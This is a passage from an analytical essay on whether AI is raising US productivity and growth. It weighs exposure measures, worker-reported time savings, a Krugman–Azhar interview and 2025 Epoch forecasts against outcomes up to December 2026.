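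The measure of exposure is another weakness. Researchers usually predict from a job's description how much AI could affect it. When Bick and colleagues compared several such predictions with what workers in each occupation really did, the predictions explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation, depending on the method. Some researchers, including Brynjolfsson and his co-authors in 2026, have instead used records of conversations with chatbots, but a program that classifies a conversation usually can't tell what the user's job is. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing documents, though only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper are both classified as editing. Repeating the payroll study with measured adoption could show whether young people are losing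 jobs where firms really use AI.

### National productivity

Brynjolfsson thinks AI's effects have begun to appear in output per hour across the whole economy. In February 2026 he estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average of about 1.4 percent over the previous decade. But economists at Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between productivity and AI adoption across the economy.

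The survey of workers gives a rough check on how much of the increase AI could explain. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, AI saved 1.62 percent of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.16 percent a year later. If people had turned every extra hour saved into useful output, productivity would have risen by a little over half a percentage point. That is less than half of the 1.3-point acceleration that Brynjolfsson saw, so something else must explain most of it, unless AI helps more than workers notice. Workers in the METR trial made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much AI helped them.

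Cowen expects AI to add the same amount, half a percentage point, to growth each year. If workers estimate their time savings accurately and use all the saved time for work, AI may already be having the effect he predicted, and his forecast could prove too low as the models improve. If the savings are half as large as workers think, or workers spend half the saved time not working, the effect is still below his forecast. Over the whole period since late 2024, hours saved have risen more slowly, by about a third of a point a year.

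Official figures for 2026 can't yet settle whether AI is raising productivity. Quarterly productivity growth often jumps by several percentage points for reasons unrelated to technology, and statisticians revise it for years afterwards. In *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (Krugman 2026), an interview recorded in June, the economist Paul Krugman said it felt like "a Solow moment", with AI visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Azhar, an independent researcher who writes about technology, agreed that the numbers didn't show it yet, though he mentioned Brynjolfsson's view. Azhar had talked to about 30 financial firms in New York. All planned to spend more on AI the next year, but none could yet point to even a 0.1 percent improvement in its business.

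Azhar saw this as a sign that firms were still learning. He read Paul David's history of electrification as showing that productivity rose only after about half of American companies had electrified, and he thought AI was a long way from that. He is right by the Census Bureau's count of firms, though AI may reach half of them before long if adoption keeps growing as it did in 2025. A better objection is that half of firms using AI isn't comparable to half having electrified, because an electrified factory ran on electricity all day, whereas a firm counts as an AI user if one department uses it now and then.

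Azhar compared revenue per employee across companies to show what a fully reorganised firm might achieve. He put the figure at about $400,000 for a company like McKinsey, $2 to $2.5 million for Meta or Google, $7 million for Mercor and nearly $10 million for Anthropic. Krugman objected that an oil refinery also has enormous revenue per employee, because it is almost all equipment. Anthropic rents equipment on a similar scale, and Mercor pays thousands of contractors who don't count as employees. The comparison shows that a company can grow very large with few staff, as Google already had, but not that an accounting firm or a hospital could use AI to raise its output per worker twentyfold.

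### Epoch's forecasts and the outcomes so far

Written forecasts are a useful check because nobody can adjust them afterwards. In their 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman forecast AI's abilities and its economic effects, mostly by extending existing trends.

| Forecast in 2025 | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the work of solving a famous problem in mathematics or physics | 2030 | Achieved; AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
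| AI writes nearly all code, while people decide what to build | 2030 | True of some engineers at Anthropic by February 2026 |
| AI companies earn several hundred billion dollars a year | 2030 | On course; Anthropic alone was at an annual rate of $81 billion |
| Economic growth of about 4 percent a year | 2030 | No sign of it yet; US growth was a little over 2 percent in 2025 |
| Growth of about 10 percent a year, once AI can do all cognitive work | About 2035 | Too early to judge |

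One of them had said it wouldn't be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. The other thought AI would probably solve a famous problem by 2030, but perhaps not the Riemann hypothesis. It took less than two years. Economic growth, by contrast, has not been unusual.

A sceptic could say that the adoption argument predicts this, and so far they would be right. The proof is an extreme case. It has almost no adoption lag, because mathematicians can use a correct proof as soon as they have checked it, but it adds practically nothing to GDP. It should make people expect AI capabilities to arrive earlier, but it is not evidence that economic impact will follow quickly.

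The growth forecasts haven't failed either. If growth rose steadily from 2 percent in 2025 to 4 percent in 2030, it would be only about 2.4 percent in 2026, well within its normal variation. The two researchers were more moderate than their podcast's reputation suggests. They remarked that economists would call them insane for predicting 10 percent growth by 2035, while people in AI would call them insane for predicting so little. They estimated that people can do about 30 percent of current US work remotely. One of them argued that automating this work over a decade might bring growth of 10 percent a year, but that 30 percent growth would require robots.

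Most other forecasters expect much less. In the large survey described earlier, the median economist and the median AI company employee both forecast growth of 2.5 percent a year. The 6,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent in total over the next three years, which is again about half a point a year. These forecasts agree so closely partly because half a point is a natural guess for someone who thinks AI will matter about as much as computers did. Economists don't always underestimate AI, as their forecasts for the METR trial show. We can't tell from a forecast of 2.5 percent whether someone doubts that AI will become very capable or that it will spread quickly.

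One of the Epoch researchers offered a rule of thumb that makes the disagreement easier to test. To add one percentage point to growth in a given year, AI has to automate about 1 percent of the tasks that people do in that year. Hours saved, an imperfect measure of tasks automated, have been rising by a third to a half of a percentage point a year. Growth of 4 percent would need them to rise by about two points a year, roughly four to six times as fast as now. If the pace doubled every year from 2026, it would reach two points a year in 2028 or 2029, in time for the forecast. If the survey still shows gains of half a point a year in 2028, growth of 4 percent by 2030 will be very unlikely, unless agents are by then doing a lot of work that employees don't think to report.
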